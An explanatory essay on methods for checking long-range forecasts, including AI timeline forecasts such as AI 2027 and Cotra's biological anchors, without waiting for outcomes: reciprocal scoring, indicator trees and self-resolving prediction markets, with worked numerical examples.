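Comparing the pace of events with the scenario also can't produce a Brier score, because the scenario gives no probability for each event. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as something so detailed could be. When they began writing, its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole, so a wrong detail is only weak evidence about whether the date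 is right.

In 2021, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog of one of his co-authors, says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he expected in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022, and a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived. This is better evidence than one year of accurate forecasts, but people chose to examine his scenario after it had begun to look right. A fair test would also include forgotten scenarios from 2021.

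Checking the inputs to a long-range model can be more informative than checking the events it predicts. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes such a check of Cotra's biological anchors model, which found a specific, correctable mistake decades before the forecast comes due. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one, so a given system would need about 65 times less computation than she expected. She had based her figure mainly on research on one fairly easy task, and had said it was the input she was least sure of.

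### Predicting the other panel

When no early result can settle a question, some researchers score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of the other group. The organisers pay the forecasters as soon as everyone has answered, and those with a smaller squared error earn more.

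The idea is that someone who expects the other group to be careful and accurate can best predict its answer by looking for the truth. This can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, only 500 million is stable.

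The example assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same figure, but the experts and superforecasters in the tournament worked for months and reached different figures.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so she should use it. If each has only a 1% chance, the group will miss it 61% of the time, so her best answer moves only about 40% of the way towards what the article implies.

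Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to no reward for accuracy. Forecasts under the two scoring methods were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than forecasts made without a reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under ordinary scoring. But it notes that the people under reciprocal scoring were predicting the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, not those of a group like their own. The experiment therefore shows that a panel's forecasts can replace actual outcomes in scoring when the panel has proven skill on the questions asked, but nobody has yet proved that any panel has such skill at forecasting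 30 years ahead.

In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged, and the researchers judged that the resulting advice held up well. This is weaker evidence because nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies governments did not adopt.

The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's views, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The newsletter Predictions argues against treating these lower figures as more reliable, because nobody has shown that skill at predicting other people's opinions is a good proxy for accuracy about the future. It compares the long-range forecasts to opinion polls. The objection is strong, because a forecaster who knows that the true chance of an event is 20% and that the group believes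 5% earns the most by answering 5%.

### Finding an early sign

Another approach is to look for near-term events that would show which long-range view is right. The organisers start with a distant question, such as whether AI will do nearly all human work by 2060. Forecasters who disagree about it propose earlier events that would change their minds. They estimate how likely each event is, and what their 2060 forecast would be if it happened and if it didn't. The organisers keep the most informative events and ask what to look for next under each outcome, forming a tree of questions. As events come due, everyone can follow the branch that matches what happened.

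An early result can help decide between two views only if their supporters gave it different probabilities. Suppose an optimist gives a 2030 milestone a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If the milestone is reached, the result favours the optimist by 6 to 1. If it is missed, the result favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. If both had said 50%, the result would not help decide between them, though each might have good reason to change their view of 2060.

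Most of the evidence from the tournament is discouraging. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the near-term questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-range indicators, so even perfect data on those indicators would do little to show who was right about 2100. Better questions might do more. Morris proposes developing them through careful exchanges between the two sides, which the organisers had not yet done.

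The choice of questions can also depend on agreement among forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes judging how informative a question is partly by how well forecasters predict one another's opinion of it. A whole panel could overrate the same question, but the event still either happens or doesn't, so forecasts can be checked against the outcome, which reciprocal scoring doesn't do.

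### A market that settles itself

In an ordinary prediction market, people earn money by moving the price towards what later happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never needs the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed chance. If that chance is 5%, about 20 people take part on average. The last forecast then serves as the answer. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each earlier one receives:

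r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before hers, q is her own, and r is the last one. Raising the probability from 30% to 50% earns her 0.17 if the market ends at 60% and loses her 0.08 if it ends back at 30%. She would earn most by matching the final forecast. The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts, so she should expect that person to be better informed than she is. Her best guess of the final forecast is therefore her own honest estimate.

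Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that everyone is rational, that they start from the same prior beliefs, and that their information is independent given the truth. Those assumptions are hard to defend for AI, because forecasters read many of the same papers and the tournament's two groups behaved as if they had started from very different beliefs.

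The paper is theoretical, and it reports that the few earlier experiments with related methods had mixed results. If the early participants share a mistake, later ones may treat their agreement as evidence, and the market will pay people for repeating the mistake.

### Can any of this test for interference?

Most early scores concern the technical part of a forecast. A benchmark result can show that AI is progressing faster than someone expected, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance of a war or a worldwide ban in the 2040s.

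Some near-term questions concern interference. The tournament's questions for 2030 include whether nuclear weapons will cause significant casualties and how many international health emergencies will involve at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups predicted about two such emergencies. The answers will help show who judges these dangers well, but not how much a war or a pandemic delays a technology.

A few years without serious interference are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 5%. The chance of five years without serious interference is 95% on the lower estimate and 77% on the higher one, so five such years would favour the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1. At least one case of serious interference in that time would favour the higher estimate by 4.6 to 1. An indicator tree could include these cases as branches, but most of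 those branches would go unused for years.

Reciprocal scoring can at least make people state how much interference would matter. Karger and colleagues recommend asking for the chance of an outcome as things stand, then for the chance if a named policy began immediately. For fusion, the policy might be a ban in every major country. Specifying an immediate start avoids the problem that governments may be more likely to ban technologies that are already advancing quickly. But the scores would show only whether forecasters had predicted the panel's opinion. If the panel imagined laboratories working undisturbed and answered 50%, a forecaster who allowed for war and answered 45% would lose money, as she would in a self-resolving market that ended at 50%.

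One reason for a forecaster to ignore disasters is that a catastrophe might prevent her from being paid. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets remove this reason by paying within weeks or months. She can include the risk and still collect, provided she expects the other forecasters to include it too.
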